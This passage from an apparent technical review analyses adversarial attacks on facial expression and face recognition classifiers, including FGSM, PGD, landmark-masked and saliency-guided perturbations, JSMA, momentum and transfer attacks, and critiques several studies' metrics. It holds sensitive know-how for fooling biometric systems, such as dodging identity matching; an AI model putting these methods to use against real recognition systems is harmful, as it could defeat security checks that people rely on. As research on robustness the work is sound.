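Elsheikh, Mohamed and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is not enough*, tested FGSM at several strengths, labelled A to E. Their classifier, HEM_Net, chooses a label by majority vote among three different networks. They report that its accuracy fell by 59.72% on CK+, 42.53% on a dataset they call RafD and 48.49% on JAFFE. RafD appears to be RAF-DB, because they expand the name as "Real-world Affective Face".

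A fall of 59.72% could mean percentage points or a share of the original accuracy. The arithmetic strongly suggests the second.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Stated fall | Accuracy left if points | Accuracy left if a share | Likely fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CK+ | 99.3% | 59.72% | 39.58% | 40.00% | 59.3 |
| RafD | 87% | 42.53% | 44.47% | 50.00% | 37 |
| JAFFE | 99% | 48.49% | 50.51% | 50.99% | 48 |

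If the falls are shares of the original accuracy rather than percentage points, the accuracy left under attack is almost exactly 40%, 50% and 51%. Three results so close to whole numbers are unlikely to be a coincidence, which suggests that the falls are shares. The difference is small for CK+ and JAFFE, but on RafD the accuracy left is 50% if the fall is a share and about 44% if it is in percentage points.

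Elsheikh and colleagues credit majority voting with making HEM_Net more robust than its member networks. Voting can help only if the networks err on different pictures. Suppose three networks each err on 30% of pictures, independently of one another. At least two of them err on the same picture only 22% of the time, so voting reduces errors. If a stronger attack raises each network's error rate to 60%, at least two err on 65% of pictures, and voting does worse than a single network.

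Errors under attack are also correlated across models. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that the same adversarial image often fools networks with different designs, and concluded that averaging several models gives no significant protection. *Adversarial robustness in deep neural networks* found that general image classifiers that draw on a changing set of networks could become less robust when they used more networks at a time. The networks' gradients became more alike, so perturbations transferred more easily. Agustin and colleagues' ensemble also failed, and changing a single pixel fooled it but not MobileNetV2 alone.

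An attacker who knows all three of HEM_Net's networks could also add their losses and follow the gradient of the sum. In the study, the ensemble helped somewhat against FGSM, but it got nearly half or more of its answers wrong on two of the three datasets, so it is hardly robust.

### Why the scores do not line up

The attacks allowed very different changes, so the accuracy each classifier kept is not a fair basis for ranking them. Agustin and colleagues scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1 and used an L∞ budget of 0.01. Dong and colleagues used an L2 budget of 0.5 for APGD. The table converts both budgets to common units, assuming that every value changes by the same amount.

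| Budget | Image size | Change per value, in brightness steps | L2 size, on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, ε = 0.01 | 75 × 75 | 2.55 | 1.3 |
| L∞, ε = 0.01 | 224 × 224 | 2.55 | 3.9 |
| L2, ε = 0.5 | 224 × 224 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The L2 budget of 0.5 permits a much smaller overall change than the budget of 0.01, although the number is fifty times larger. An L2 attack can still alter a few values by far more than 0.33 steps, so neither budget is stricter in every respect. The first two rows show that the same ε allows an L2 change three times as large when the picture has three times as many pixels along each side.

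The size of the change an ε allows also depends on how pixel values are scaled. Some programs store them between −1 and 1, where an ε of 0.01 equals half as many brightness steps as it does on a scale from 0 to 1. Agustin and colleagues also give their budget as "0.01%" in one place. Taken literally, that is about 0.03 of a brightness step, which would be lost when saving the picture to an ordinary image file. The strengths A to E in the HEM_Net study cannot be compared with either budget without knowing the ε for each letter.

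*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a variant of FGSM that multiplies ε by the gradient itself instead of its sign. In that variant, ε is not the largest change to any pixel, so the two versions are different attacks even when ε is the same.

Studies may also measure success differently. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, define the fooling rate as the percentage of adversarial images that the model gets wrong. By this definition, an attack that changed nothing would have a fooling rate of 32% against a classifier with 68% accuracy on AffectNet, although its attack success rate would be 0%.

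Finally, more labels give an attacker more ways to succeed. In an identity recognition experiment, *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) used PGD to alter facial attributes while preserving identity. Accuracy under attack fell from around 85% with 5,000 identities to around 70% with a million. Going from seven expressions to eight is a far smaller increase, but it still adds one more wrong label that would count as success for an untargeted attack.

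A fair comparison of whole-image and region-focused attacks must use the same classifier, images, norm, perturbation budget and number of steps, and vary only the area each attack may alter.

### Surviving FGSM shows little

A successful attack proves that a damaging change exists within the budget, but such a change may also exist when an attack fails to find it. Accuracy under FGSM is therefore an upper limit on accuracy under the best possible attack, which can be much lower.

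Suppose the loss rises for the first three brightness steps along the FGSM direction and then falls. With ε = 8, FGSM overshoots the peak and may produce a picture that the classifier labels correctly. The test would then record a success for the classifier, although a change of three steps was enough to fool it. BIM with a step of 1 would find the peak.

In an identity-matching example from *AdvBiom* (2023), PGD, which takes repeated steps, lowered the similarity score between two pictures of the same person more than FGSM did, though its changes were also easier to see. After the PGD attack, the face matcher ArcFace scored the pair at 0.12, below its 0.36 threshold for a match.

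Training on FGSM images can make the test even more misleading. FGSM computes its pattern from the correct label, so a network may learn to read the label from the pattern instead of the face, a fault known as label leaking. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found that starting the training attack from a random point helped to prevent this in general image classifiers. Training can also cause gradient masking, in which the network's gradients no longer help the attacker find changes that fool it, even though such changes still exist.

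Agustin and colleagues retrained their MobileNetV2 on stored FGSM images. The retrained model classified a happy face correctly at ε = 0.03 but as angry at 0.04. FGSM takes only one step, so a different perturbation within the 0.03 budget may still have fooled the model. That would be less likely only if a stronger attack, such as PGD with many steps and several random starts, had also failed.

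## Confining the change to the eyes, nose and mouth

A program can confine any whole-image attack to part of the image by multiplying its changes, δ, by a mask M, which is 1 for every pixel that may change and 0 for the rest. For an attack on the mouth, the product M ⊙ δ keeps the changes to the mouth and sets all others to zero. Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020) tested this method on everyday photographs in *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples* and found that it was enough to produce an effective regional attack. The attacker still has to choose which pixels to include in the mask, and the attack loses some power because it can't change the others.

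### Drawing the mask

The dlib library returns its 68 landmarks in a fixed order. Points 1 to 17 follow the jaw, 18 to 27 the brows, 28 to 36 the nose, 37 to 48 the eyes and 49 to 68 the lips. To mark out the mouth, the program takes the last 20 points and draws their convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. It does the same for each eye and the nose, then sets every pixel inside these hulls to 1 and all other pixels to 0.

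The result depends heavily on which points go into each hull. The six points of an eye follow the eyelids, so their hull leaves out the brow, and an attacker who wants to disguise fear or anger would add the brow points. The nose points run down the bridge and along the base, so their hull is a narrow triangle that misses much of the sides of the nose, where disgust produces wrinkles. A single hull around all 68 points contains nearly everything between the brows and the chin, including the cheeks, so an attack inside it covers most of the face.

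Small hulls are also sensitive to landmark errors. Suppose in a 224-pixel crop the mouth is 60 pixels wide and 24 high, an eye is 30 wide and 10 high, and both hulls are roughly rectangular. If the detector places every landmark 4 pixels too low, the mask still covers 83% of the mouth but only 60% of the eye. A 4-pixel margin on every side would restore full coverage, but it would enlarge the mouth region by 51% and the eye region by 128%, mostly with skin that may matter less to the classifier.

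Two results from identity recognition suggest that such errors matter in practice. In *Phantom*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that face recognition and face-swapping software could not exploit them. Their masks came from a program that assigns each pixel to a part of the face. When a hand or an extreme pose left at least one facial feature out of the mask, the protection was weaker and the noise easier to see. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a visible patch worn on the forehead. Removing the strip nearest the eyebrows almost eliminated the patch's effect, while trimming the top made little difference.

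### Running the attack inside the mask

Three changes turn the iterative attack from the previous section into a region-focused one:

1. Before the first round, locate the landmarks in the clean picture, draw the hulls and fill them to form M.
2. For a random start, add noise only inside M.
3. In every round, multiply the step by the mask: xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α · M ⊙ sign(g(xₖ)).

The program still computes a new gradient, clips the values and repeats as before.

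The program should apply the mask before it scales the change to fit an L2 budget. Otherwise, changes that the mask later removes would use up part of the budget.

In the four-pixel picture from the previous section, a mask of (1, 0, 0, 1) lets only the first and last pixels change. The toy classifier is most sensitive to these two. With ε = 2, surprise gains 0.20 from the first pixel and 0.16 from the last, or 0.36 in total. Fear led by 0.40, so the label stays fear, although changing all four pixels at this ε was enough to change it. With ε = 3, surprise gains 0.54 from the two pixels, and the classifier outputs surprise.

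A simpler method is to run the whole-image attack first and apply the mask once, to the finished perturbation. Liu, Su and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Imperceptible Face Forgery Attack via Adversarial Semantic Mask* to fool detectors of forged faces. For FGSM, masking at the end gives the same result as masking during the attack, because the only gradient comes from the clean picture. In an iterative attack, each later gradient comes from a picture whose background has already changed. The resulting changes to the mouth are suited to that altered background, but the mask then restores the original one.

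In the *Phantom* experiments on identity recognition, the system failed to pick the original photograph as the best match for 84.6% of the altered pictures when the mask was applied in every round. When the mask was applied only at the end, the system failed for about 73%. A comparison that masks a finished whole-image perturbation would therefore understate how effective a region-focused attack can be.

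### What a smaller area costs

At the same budget and in the same norm, the best region-focused attack can't beat the best whole-image attack. Every change that the region-focused attacker may make is also open to the whole-image attacker, who can simply leave the rest of the picture alone. In symbols,

max J(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and δ = 0 outside M

is never larger than

max J(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

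The argument holds for every classifier and every norm, because it relies only on the fact that any change allowed in an attack on the eyes, nose and mouth is also allowed in a whole-image attack. It doesn't show how large the gap is.

For small changes under an L∞ budget of ε, the masked attack can raise the loss by at most ε Σ |gᵢ|, summed over the values inside M. This is R times the whole-image gain, where R is the share of the total gradient size that lies inside the mask. The masked attack therefore needs a budget of ε/R to match the whole-image attack. Ruijie Yang of Beihang University has presented a softer version of the mask, with a separate limit for each region. The gain is then Σ εᵢ|gᵢ|, so a looser limit around the mouth can make up for a tighter one on the cheeks.

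If a mask contained 20% of the pixels and 60% of the gradient (invented figures), its pixels would be, on average, three times as sensitive as those in the whole picture. Each entry in the table except the largest change is a percentage of the value for whole-image FGSM.

| | Whole image, budget ε | Mask, budget ε | Mask, budget 1.67ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any value (L∞) | ε | ε | 1.67ε |
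| First-order gain in loss | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Total change (L1) | 100% | 20% | 33% |
| L2 size | 100% | 45% | 75% |

To have the same effect as the whole-image attack, the masked attack must change each pixel in the mask by two thirds more, but its total change is only a third as large. Whether that counts as a smaller perturbation depends on the norm. If R were 20%, the same as the mask's share of the pixels, the masked attack would need five times the per-pixel budget, and its total change would equal that of the whole-image attack.

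In the last row, the masked attack has the same effect as the whole-image attack with a smaller L2 size. This is consistent with the subset argument, because FGSM spreads its change evenly and so is not the best whole-image attack under an L2 budget. Masking an attack designed for L2 could only reduce its gain. The same reasoning probably explains a result from Ozbulak and colleagues, whose attacks also move every pixel by a fixed step. Confining the changes to a central square usually lowered their average L2 size but always raised the average largest change.

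Confining an attack to a small area weakens it largely because the change to each pixel is limited. In a test on identity recognition, Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, removed that limit by replacing part of the face with a visible patch. Their untargeted attack succeeded on 46.3% of pictures when the patch covered 1% of the image, 76.4% at 2% and 99.5% at 10%.

### When the smaller attack does better

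The subset argument compares the best possible attacks, which real algorithms may not find. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Vulnerability of Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, attacked a network that estimates where a person is looking. They used a version of BIM with ε = 32 to push the estimate towards a chosen direction, and varied only which part of the face the attack could alter. A smaller angle in the table means a more successful attack, because the estimate ended up closer to the chosen direction.

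| Where the attack could change pixels | Average distance from the chosen direction |
|---|---|
| Eyes | 0.28° |
| Eyes, nose and mouth | 0.41° |
| Face without eyes, nose and mouth | 1.05° |
| Whole face | 1.42° |
| Nose and mouth | 4.40° |
| Mouth | 26.6° |
| Nose | 30.3° |

The attack on the eyes alone did better than the attack on the whole face, although the whole-face attacker could have made the same changes. The step size may be the reason. BIM moves every permitted pixel by a full step in each round, so it is more likely to overshoot the target when it can change more pixels. When Xu and colleagues halved the step from 0.25 to 0.125, the whole-face error fell from 1.42° to 0.67°. Overshooting should matter less in an untargeted attack on an expression classifier, because any wrong label counts as success.

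The subset argument also doesn't show which attack works better when the attacker makes a perturbation on one model and uses it against another. Some of the whole-image changes may exploit peculiarities of the first model, and leaving them out might help. Liu and colleagues made masked perturbations on one forgery detector, based on the Xception network, and tested them on another, based on ResNet-50. The masked perturbations succeeded on 31.7% of pictures, against 18.5% for whole-image PGD, while the two attacks were almost equal on the first detector. However, the masked attack also used a different loss, so the mask may not have caused the difference.

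Ozbulak and colleagues started with perturbations that already fooled a second network, then repeated the same attack with masks that confined it to smaller regions. When the attack was limited to 17% of the pixels, between 52% and 73% of the pictures still fooled the second network, depending on the pair of networks. At 45% of the pixels, the range was 75% to 83%. Because every picture had fooled the second network without a mask, the experiment could measure only how much masking reduced the attack's success.

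### Wang's experiment on identity recognition

*Improved Facial Mask-Based Adversarial Attack for Deep Face Recognition Models* (Wang, 2024) compared whole-image and landmark-based attacks on identity recognition, not expression recognition. Wang trained a ResNet-50 network on CASIA-FaceV5, a collection of face photographs, and the network identified 97.45% of clean pictures correctly.

Wang drew the hulls with dlib's 68 landmarks and OpenCV, then used FGSM to attack either the whole image or only the landmark region. An iterative version took ten steps of ε/10 inside the region. A universal attack used one fixed pattern, learned for many faces. Pixel values are on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the accuracy that remained after each attack, which Wang calls the "success rate", although a lower number means a more successful attack.

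| Attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, whole image | 94.04% | 51.12% | 20.01% | 7.32% |
| FGSM, landmark region | 95.41% | 91.33% | 56.07% | 20.43% |
| Iterative, landmark region | 91.33% | 75.15% | 44.90% | 18.30% |
| Universal, landmark region | 96.34% | 90.47% | 58.22% | 46.29% |

At ε = 0.05, or about 13 of 255 brightness steps, whole-image FGSM lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points and landmark FGSM by only 6. The gap was much narrower at ε = 0.3, but that setting allows a change of about 77 steps.

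The choice of attack algorithm matters. At ε = 0.01, the iterative attack confined to the landmark region did more damage than FGSM did on the whole image. Wang didn't run an iterative attack on the whole image, so the table doesn't show how much a strong whole-image attack would have outperformed a strong regional one.

The region was also larger than "facial landmarks" suggests. Wang counted 50,175 altered pixels for the whole-image attack, one fewer than a 224 × 224 picture contains. Landmark FGSM altered 20,982, so the region probably covered about 42% of the picture. Wang lists the jawline among the landmarks, so the hull may have enclosed most of the face. The universal pattern altered 40,147 pixels, or 80% of the picture, perhaps because it combined the masks of faces in slightly different positions.

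The accuracies allow a rough estimate of R. Landmark FGSM needed three times the budget of whole-image FGSM, ε = 0.3 rather than 0.1, to do about as much damage. To match the whole-image result at ε = 0.05, it would have needed a little over 0.1, or somewhat more than twice the budget. If the required budget is ε/R, R was between about a third and a half. A region with 42% of the pixels would have an R of 42% if it were just as sensitive as the rest of the image.

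Wang's results therefore provide little evidence that the landmark region was unusually sensitive. The estimate is crude because the ε/R rule assumes small changes, and FGSM can overshoot with perturbations this large. A tighter mask around the eyes, nose and mouth might also have a higher R relative to its size.

### Was the landmark attack better hidden?

Wang concludes that the landmark attacks are much harder to notice because their pictures scored 0.99 on SSIM, a similarity measure on which identical pictures score 1, while those from the whole-image attack scored 0.36. The other measurements cast doubt on this comparison. The fourth column below shows the total change divided by the number of altered pixels.

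| Attack | Altered pixels | Total change (L1) | Change per altered pixel | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, whole image | 50,175 | 1,883,223 | 37.5 | 0.36 |
| FGSM, landmark region | 20,982 | 106,789 | 5.1 | 0.99 |
| Iterative, landmark region | 20,901 | 98,981 | 4.7 | 0.99 |
| Universal, landmark region | 40,147 | 252,830 | 6.3 | 0.98 |

FGSM changes nearly every value it is allowed to alter by the full ε, so the whole-image and landmark FGSM attacks should have almost the same change per altered pixel at equal strength. But the whole-image figure is more than seven times the landmark figure.

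Wang gives no ε for these measurements, but it can be estimated from the reported changes. If each figure sums the changes to a pixel's three colour values on the 0 to 255 scale, 37.5 means 12.5 steps per value, which fits ε = 0.05. The landmark figure of 5.1 means 1.7 steps per value, or an ε of about 0.007. That is below the weakest attack in the accuracy table, which left the network 95.41% accurate. The pictures with an SSIM of 0.99 therefore seem to come from an attack that barely reduced the network's accuracy.

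SSIM would be higher for the landmark attack even at equal strength, because it averages over the whole picture and the untouched parts score 1. If the landmark region had scored 0.36, as the whole-image attack did, and the other 58% of the picture was unchanged, the average would be about 0.73. That is higher than 0.36 but still far below 0.99.

A fairer comparison would use attacks that do equal damage. To match the whole-image attack, landmark FGSM needed two to three times the budget on 42% of the pixels, so its total change would have been roughly 0.8 to 1.3 times as large. On this estimate, the landmark attack's total change is little or no smaller, and it changes each affected pixel more.

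The *Phantom* experiments compared regions under the same limit of 16 brightness steps, again in identity recognition. They also measured FID, which is lower when the statistics of two sets of pictures are more alike.

| Where the attack could change pixels | Original no longer the best match | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle around the face | 85.8% | 0.90 | 35.1 |
| Face only | 84.6% | 0.94 | 24.6 |
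| Outside the face | 0.0% | 0.94 | 29.3 |

Leaving the hair and background unchanged reduced protection by about one percentage point and made the pictures measurably closer to the originals. This is good evidence that a mask can improve the trade-off between protection and similarity to the original, but the mask covered the whole face. Kim and colleagues also tried smaller areas, such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and report that areas that were too small made the attack less effective or left visible distortions. SSIM and FID can't replace asking people whether they notice the change or still see the same expression.

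### Identity is not expression

Some attacks on identity recognition concentrate on the eyes, nose and mouth without a hand-drawn mask. AdvFaces trains a network to produce perturbations and penalizes their L2 size above a threshold. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) says that the network learned to change mainly these three features, and that its pictures looked better than those from FGSM or PGD. Hwang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Deep-Learning-Based Face Recognition Systems Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, cite a success rate for AdvFaces of 97.22% when the goal was only to hide a person's identity from the FaceNet system, and 24.30% when the goal was to imitate a particular other person.

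The best region to attack can differ even between models built for the same task. *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) tested stickers of one size in ten combinations of positions. The most effective combination varied a lot among three identity recognition systems. FaceNet relied on the eyes, nose and mouth, while ArcFace and CosFace also used the folds that run from the nose to the corners of the mouth.

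These results don't carry over directly to expression classifiers. An expression classifier should ignore lasting features such as the shape of the face, so its gradient might be more concentrated around the brows, eyes and lips than Wang's results suggest for identity. Or it might be less concentrated than expected, since classifiers gained a lot from the rest of the face on RAF-DB.

### The missing test on expression classifiers

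No published study appears to have compared attacking an expression classifier through the eyes, nose and mouth with using the same attack on an equally large area elsewhere on the face. *SRED*, the driver-monitoring study, comes closest because it examined how vulnerable the landmark regions are. *Leaving Some Facial Features Behind* (2024) tested an expression classifier after removing facial features. Accuracy for disgust seemed to rise slightly, but the study tested occlusion rather than an adversarial attack.

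Equal area matters because an attack on a large region can be more effective simply because it can change more pixels. In the gaze experiment, attacking the face outside the eyes, nose and mouth worked far better than attacking the nose or the mouth, although the network's attention to that area was low. The area had many more pixels, and each could add a little to the attack's effect. Comparing only the landmark region with the whole image would have a similar problem, because attacks on the landmark region might be less effective just because it is smaller.

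Ozbulak and colleagues show how to separate the effect of a region's area from that of its position. They compared masks covering a central square, a frame around the edge or randomly scattered pixels, all with nearly the same number of pixels. In one test, they used masks covering about 17% of the picture to make perturbations on ResNet-50 that also fooled VGG-16. The average L2 size of these perturbations was 2.79 for the central square, 3.81 for the random pixels and 4.32 for the frame. Position therefore mattered even when the areas were nearly equal, probably because the object in an everyday photograph tends to be near the centre.

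The obvious control regions are the cheeks and forehead, but dlib places no landmarks there. An experimenter could instead scale patches in those regions to the distance between the eyes. *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) covered the eyes with a band whose height was a fixed fraction of that distance, so the band grew with the face. The experimenter could then trim the cheek and forehead patches to exactly as many pixels as the landmark mask.

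The forehead patch should be well away from the eyebrows, because *On adversarial patches* (2019) found that a forehead sticker worked better against an identity recognition system the closer it was to the eyebrows. The cheeks also convey expression, since they rise and crease in a smile. The experimenter should therefore report each expression separately and add a third control of randomly scattered pixels.

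A useful experiment could take about 1,000 RAF-DB faces that two or more classifiers label correctly, and attack each face in five ways:

- anywhere in the picture
- inside the eyes, brows, nose and mouth
- inside equally large patches of cheek and forehead
- at an equal number of random pixels
- inside the landmark mask after shifting it by a few pixels, to measure the effect of landmark error

Each attack should use PGD or APGD with the same number of steps and random starts, first with an L∞ budget and then with an L2 budget. For each attack, the experimenter should find the smallest ε that changes the label of each face. Dividing the whole-image ε by the landmark ε would give an effective R for that face, and the experimenter could compare this R with the share of the gradient inside the mask.

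The subset argument also provides a check on the attacks. If an attack succeeds inside the mask but the whole-image attack fails on the same face at the same ε, the whole-image attack has failed to find a valid perturbation. Restarting it from the masked perturbation would correct the error.

With 1,000 faces and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a 10-point difference between the landmark mask and the controls would be clear. If the landmark mask did no better than equal-sized patches of cheek and forehead, its success would come from the number of pixels changed rather than their position on the face. If it did much better than the patches but much worse than the whole-image attack, the classifier would be especially sensitive around the eyes, nose and mouth, but changing the rest of the image would still add a lot to the attack's success.

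## Attacks placed where the classifier is most sensitive

A landmark mask follows the anatomy of the face, regardless of what the classifier has learned. An attacker with access to the model can instead compute a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each pixel or region affects the model's output, and perturb the areas that affect it most. Different kinds of saliency map measure different things, so they can highlight different parts of the same face.

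### Input gradients

The simplest map shows |gᵢ|, the size of each entry in the gradient that FGSM already uses.

An attacker who wants to alter only k values can keep the k largest entries and set the mask to 0 everywhere else. For small changes under an L∞ budget, no other mask of the same size does better. In the four-pixel picture, one step in the best direction on each pixel moves surprise closer to fear by 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.08 respectively, a total of 0.25. Changing only the first and last pixels gives 0.18, or 72% of the full effect. Closing the gap of 0.40 takes about 2.2 steps per pixel with these two, 1.6 with all four and 5.7 with the two least sensitive.

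A gradient mask also provides a standard for judging a landmark mask. If both cover 20% of the picture, the landmark mask's R, the share of the whole-image effect that remains available, can at most equal the gradient mask's. A much lower R would mean that facial anatomy is a poor guide to where the classifier is sensitive.

Gradient maps tend to be speckled, with sensitive pixels scattered among insensitive ones, and a tiny change to the picture can alter them sharply. Li and Shao (2025), in *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples*, attribute this instability to kinks in the functions that networks are built from. SmoothGrad reduces the instability by averaging the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the picture.

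### Class activation maps

A class activation map works with regions instead of single pixels. It uses the feature maps of a late layer, each of which records how strongly one learned feature appears at each position on a coarse grid, commonly 7 × 7. The best-known version, Grad-CAM, gives each feature map Aₖ a weight wₖ, which is the average gradient of the chosen label's score with respect to that map. It then adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values:

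map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ)

The program enlarges the result to the size of the picture. Bright areas are those where features that support the label are strongly present.

Score-CAM weights feature maps without using gradients. It uses each map to hide part of the image and measures the score the label still gets, much as an occlusion experiment does. Liang (2021) combines this masking with gradients in SA-CAM, which removes redundant masks and uses a gradient term to correct the remaining weights.

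These maps are too coarse to place a perturbation precisely. On a 7 × 7 grid, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 224-pixel crop, so an eye 30 pixels wide and 10 high fits inside one cell, and the map can't separate the eyelid from the skin beside it. A bright cell shows that the classifier used evidence from that area, but faint changes to those pixels won't necessarily change the score.

### Choosing pixels with the Jacobian

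The Jacobian is a table of how every output responds to every input value. For seven expressions and a 224-pixel colour picture, it has just over a million entries. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) uses it to find pixels that raise a chosen wrong label and lower the others at the same time. Let aᵢ be the rate at which the target label's score rises as value i increases, and bᵢ the combined rate for all other labels. The saliency of value i is

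Sᵢ = aᵢ|bᵢ| if aᵢ > 0 and bᵢ < 0, and 0 otherwise.

The attack changes the most salient pixels by a large amount, recomputes the table and repeats until the label changes. It therefore keeps the number of changed pixels (L0) small, whereas FGSM limits the largest change to any pixel (L∞).

In the toy picture with surprise as the target, the first pixel has a saliency of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and the third only 0.0001. The other two score 0 because raising them moves the classifier toward fear. Raising only the first pixel by five steps, from 120 to 125, is enough to change the label, whereas FGSM altered all four pixels by two steps each.

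JSMA is slow, and Gao (2025), in *FastJSMA*, gives three reasons: it needs a separate backward pass for each output, it evaluates saliency over the whole table, and it repeats both steps in every round. Gao says that researchers have largely abandoned the method because it is so slow, and proposes an approximation called gradient decoupling to speed it up. The separate backward passes should be less of a problem for expression recognition, which needs seven per round, than for a network with 1,000 categories.

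### Turning a map into an attack on expressions

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Generating facial expression adversarial examples based on saliency map*, used a saliency map to attack expression recognition. An attack of this type can also include a face detector and momentum, as follows:

1. Locate the face and set the saliency map to 0 outside it, so that the hair and background stay unchanged.
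2. Keep the most salient pixels, for example the top 10%, as the mask.
3. Run an iterative attack inside the mask, with momentum to steady its direction.

Momentum means that each round uses a running total of past gradients instead of the latest gradient alone:

mₖ₊₁ = μmₖ + g(xₖ) / ‖g(xₖ)‖₁
xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · M ⊙ sign(mₖ₊₁))

Dividing by the L1 norm stops a round with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The factor μ sets how much of the previous total carries over into each round, and at μ = 1 every round counts equally. Suppose one pixel's scaled gradient is +3 in the first round and −1 in the second. Without momentum, the attack raises the pixel and then lowers it. With μ = 1, the total after two rounds is +2, so the attack raises the pixel both times.

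The steadier path that momentum produces is less likely to follow irregularities specific to one model, which should help the perturbation transfer to others. In *FACESEC* (2021), a test on identity recognition, momentum improved the transfer of PGD attacks on FaceNet by about 10%, and making the perturbation on several models at once improved it by 31%. Both gains depended heavily on the type of perturbation.

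A perturbation computed for one facial task may also affect another. *Sibling-Attack* (2023) attacked identity recognition with the help of a model that recognises facial attributes, and the resulting perturbations transferred better to other identity models. When the researchers divided the 18 attributes into four groups by position, those of the mouth region helped less than those of the eyes, nose or rest of the face. An attack on an expression classifier might therefore disturb identity recognition too, but less so if most of its changes are around the mouth.

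### Finding a single sensitive point

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Point Adversarial Self Mining*, took localisation to its limit and searched for the one pixel whose alteration did the most harm. Their aim was to train a better expression classifier. Their method, PASM, has four steps:

1. Train a teacher network on ordinary pictures.
2. Use a one-pixel attack on the teacher to find the most damaging position in each training picture, and erase a square around it.
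3. Train a student network of the same design on the altered pictures, using both the correct labels and the teacher's scores.
4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat from step 2.

The search needs no gradients. It starts with a set of candidate positions and combines three of them, r₁, r₂ and r₃, to produce a new one:

new position = r₁ + k(r₂ − r₃)

If the three positions are (100, 150), (120, 140) and (110, 150) and k is 0.5, the new position is (105, 145). A new candidate is kept only if it does better than the candidates it came from. The attack limits only the number of pixels changed, so it can change the chosen pixel a great deal. The most damaging position may therefore differ from the one with the largest gradient, because the gradient describes only the effect of slight changes.

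The search took about 10 seconds per picture, so one pass through RAF-DB's 12,271 training pictures would take about 34 hours if they were processed individually.

Liu and colleagues show the chosen points on sample faces but don't count how many fall on the eyes, nose, mouth or elsewhere. The points vary from face to face and move as the network learns. The researchers chose a one-pixel search partly because earlier studies had found that only a few facial regions matter for expression, but PASM includes no test of whether the points fall in those regions.

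The fairest test of the locations compares PASM with two other ways of choosing what to erase. Random erasing picks a position by chance, and adversarial erasing picks a region from an attention map. All three classifiers used the ResNet-34 network design and trained for one round without a teacher.

| What the program erased | RAF-DB | FER2013 |
|---|---|---|
| A random region | 85.93% | 72.92% |
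| A region from an attention map | 86.57% | 73.08% |
| A square around the most damaging pixel | 86.86% | 73.24% |

On RAF-DB, PASM beats random erasing by about 29 of the 3,068 test pictures. It beats the attention map by about nine, too few to show that the point search finds better locations. Filling the squares with random values instead of the attack's colour gave 86.93%, so how the program erased a region hardly mattered. The size of the square, from 23 to 39 pixels a side (about 1% to 3% of the picture), hardly mattered either.

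The full method did better, reaching 87.54% on RAF-DB after one round and 88.68% after three. On FER2013, accuracy began to fall after the second round. Because the teacher and the repetition contributed to these results, they are weaker evidence for the value of the chosen points. The same is true of PASM's score of 83.27% on partly obstructed RAF-DB faces, compared with 78.78% for random erasing.

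### Features that several models share

A perturbation placed where one model is most sensitive may work poorly against a different model. If the first model relies mainly on the eyes and the second on the mouth, an attack computed on the first will mostly change the eyes, which matter less to the second. Li and Shao designed their attention-aggregated attack to address this problem in identity recognition.

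An identity recognition network turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and two faces match if their embeddings are similar enough. In a dodging attack, the attacker alters one of two pictures of the same person so that they no longer match. The attention-aggregated attack has two stages:

1. Run an ordinary momentum attack for several rounds. At each round, record how strongly the similarity score depends on each feature in one of the network's middle layers.
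2. Add up these records to form a fixed map of important features. Then start again from the clean picture and use the map to disrupt all of those features together.

The first stage is based on the observation that, as an iterative attack weakens the features the model first relied on, the model's sensitivity shifts to others. Li and Shao reason that another model may rely on these later features from the start. The ordinary momentum attack also reaches these features, but it follows only the current gradient and may stop attacking a feature before disrupting it fully.

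They tested the attack on 3,000 pairs of faces, with a limit of 8 brightness steps and ten rounds. They compared it with the momentum attack and with LGC, which hides four small squares around randomly chosen landmarks in each round to make the attack depend less on any one feature. The table gives success rates for dodging.

| Model used to make the attack | Model attacked | Momentum | LGC | Attention-aggregated |
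|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | ArcFace | 45.4% | 46.1% | 53.2% |
| FaceNet | SphereFace | 70.1% | 71.8% | 78.2% |
| ArcFace | FaceNet | 61.6% | 63.6% | 69.1% |
| MobileNet-V2 | ResNet-50 | 64.0% | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| CosFace-IR | ArcFace-IR | 99.7% | 99.7% | 98.8% |

The new attack's success rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the momentum attack's in the first four rows. It did slightly worse in the last row, where the two models had the same architecture and the older attacks almost always succeeded. Adding random transformations of the picture during the attack widened the new attack's advantage to about 16 points (67.7% against 51.9%) for attacks made on FaceNet and tested on ArcFace.

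The size of the budget mattered much more than the choice of features. When Li and Shao made perturbations on MobileFace and tested them on ResNet-50, increasing the budget from 4 steps to 8 raised the momentum attack's success rate from 31.3% of pairs to 89.4%, and the new attack's from 36.7% to 93.4%.

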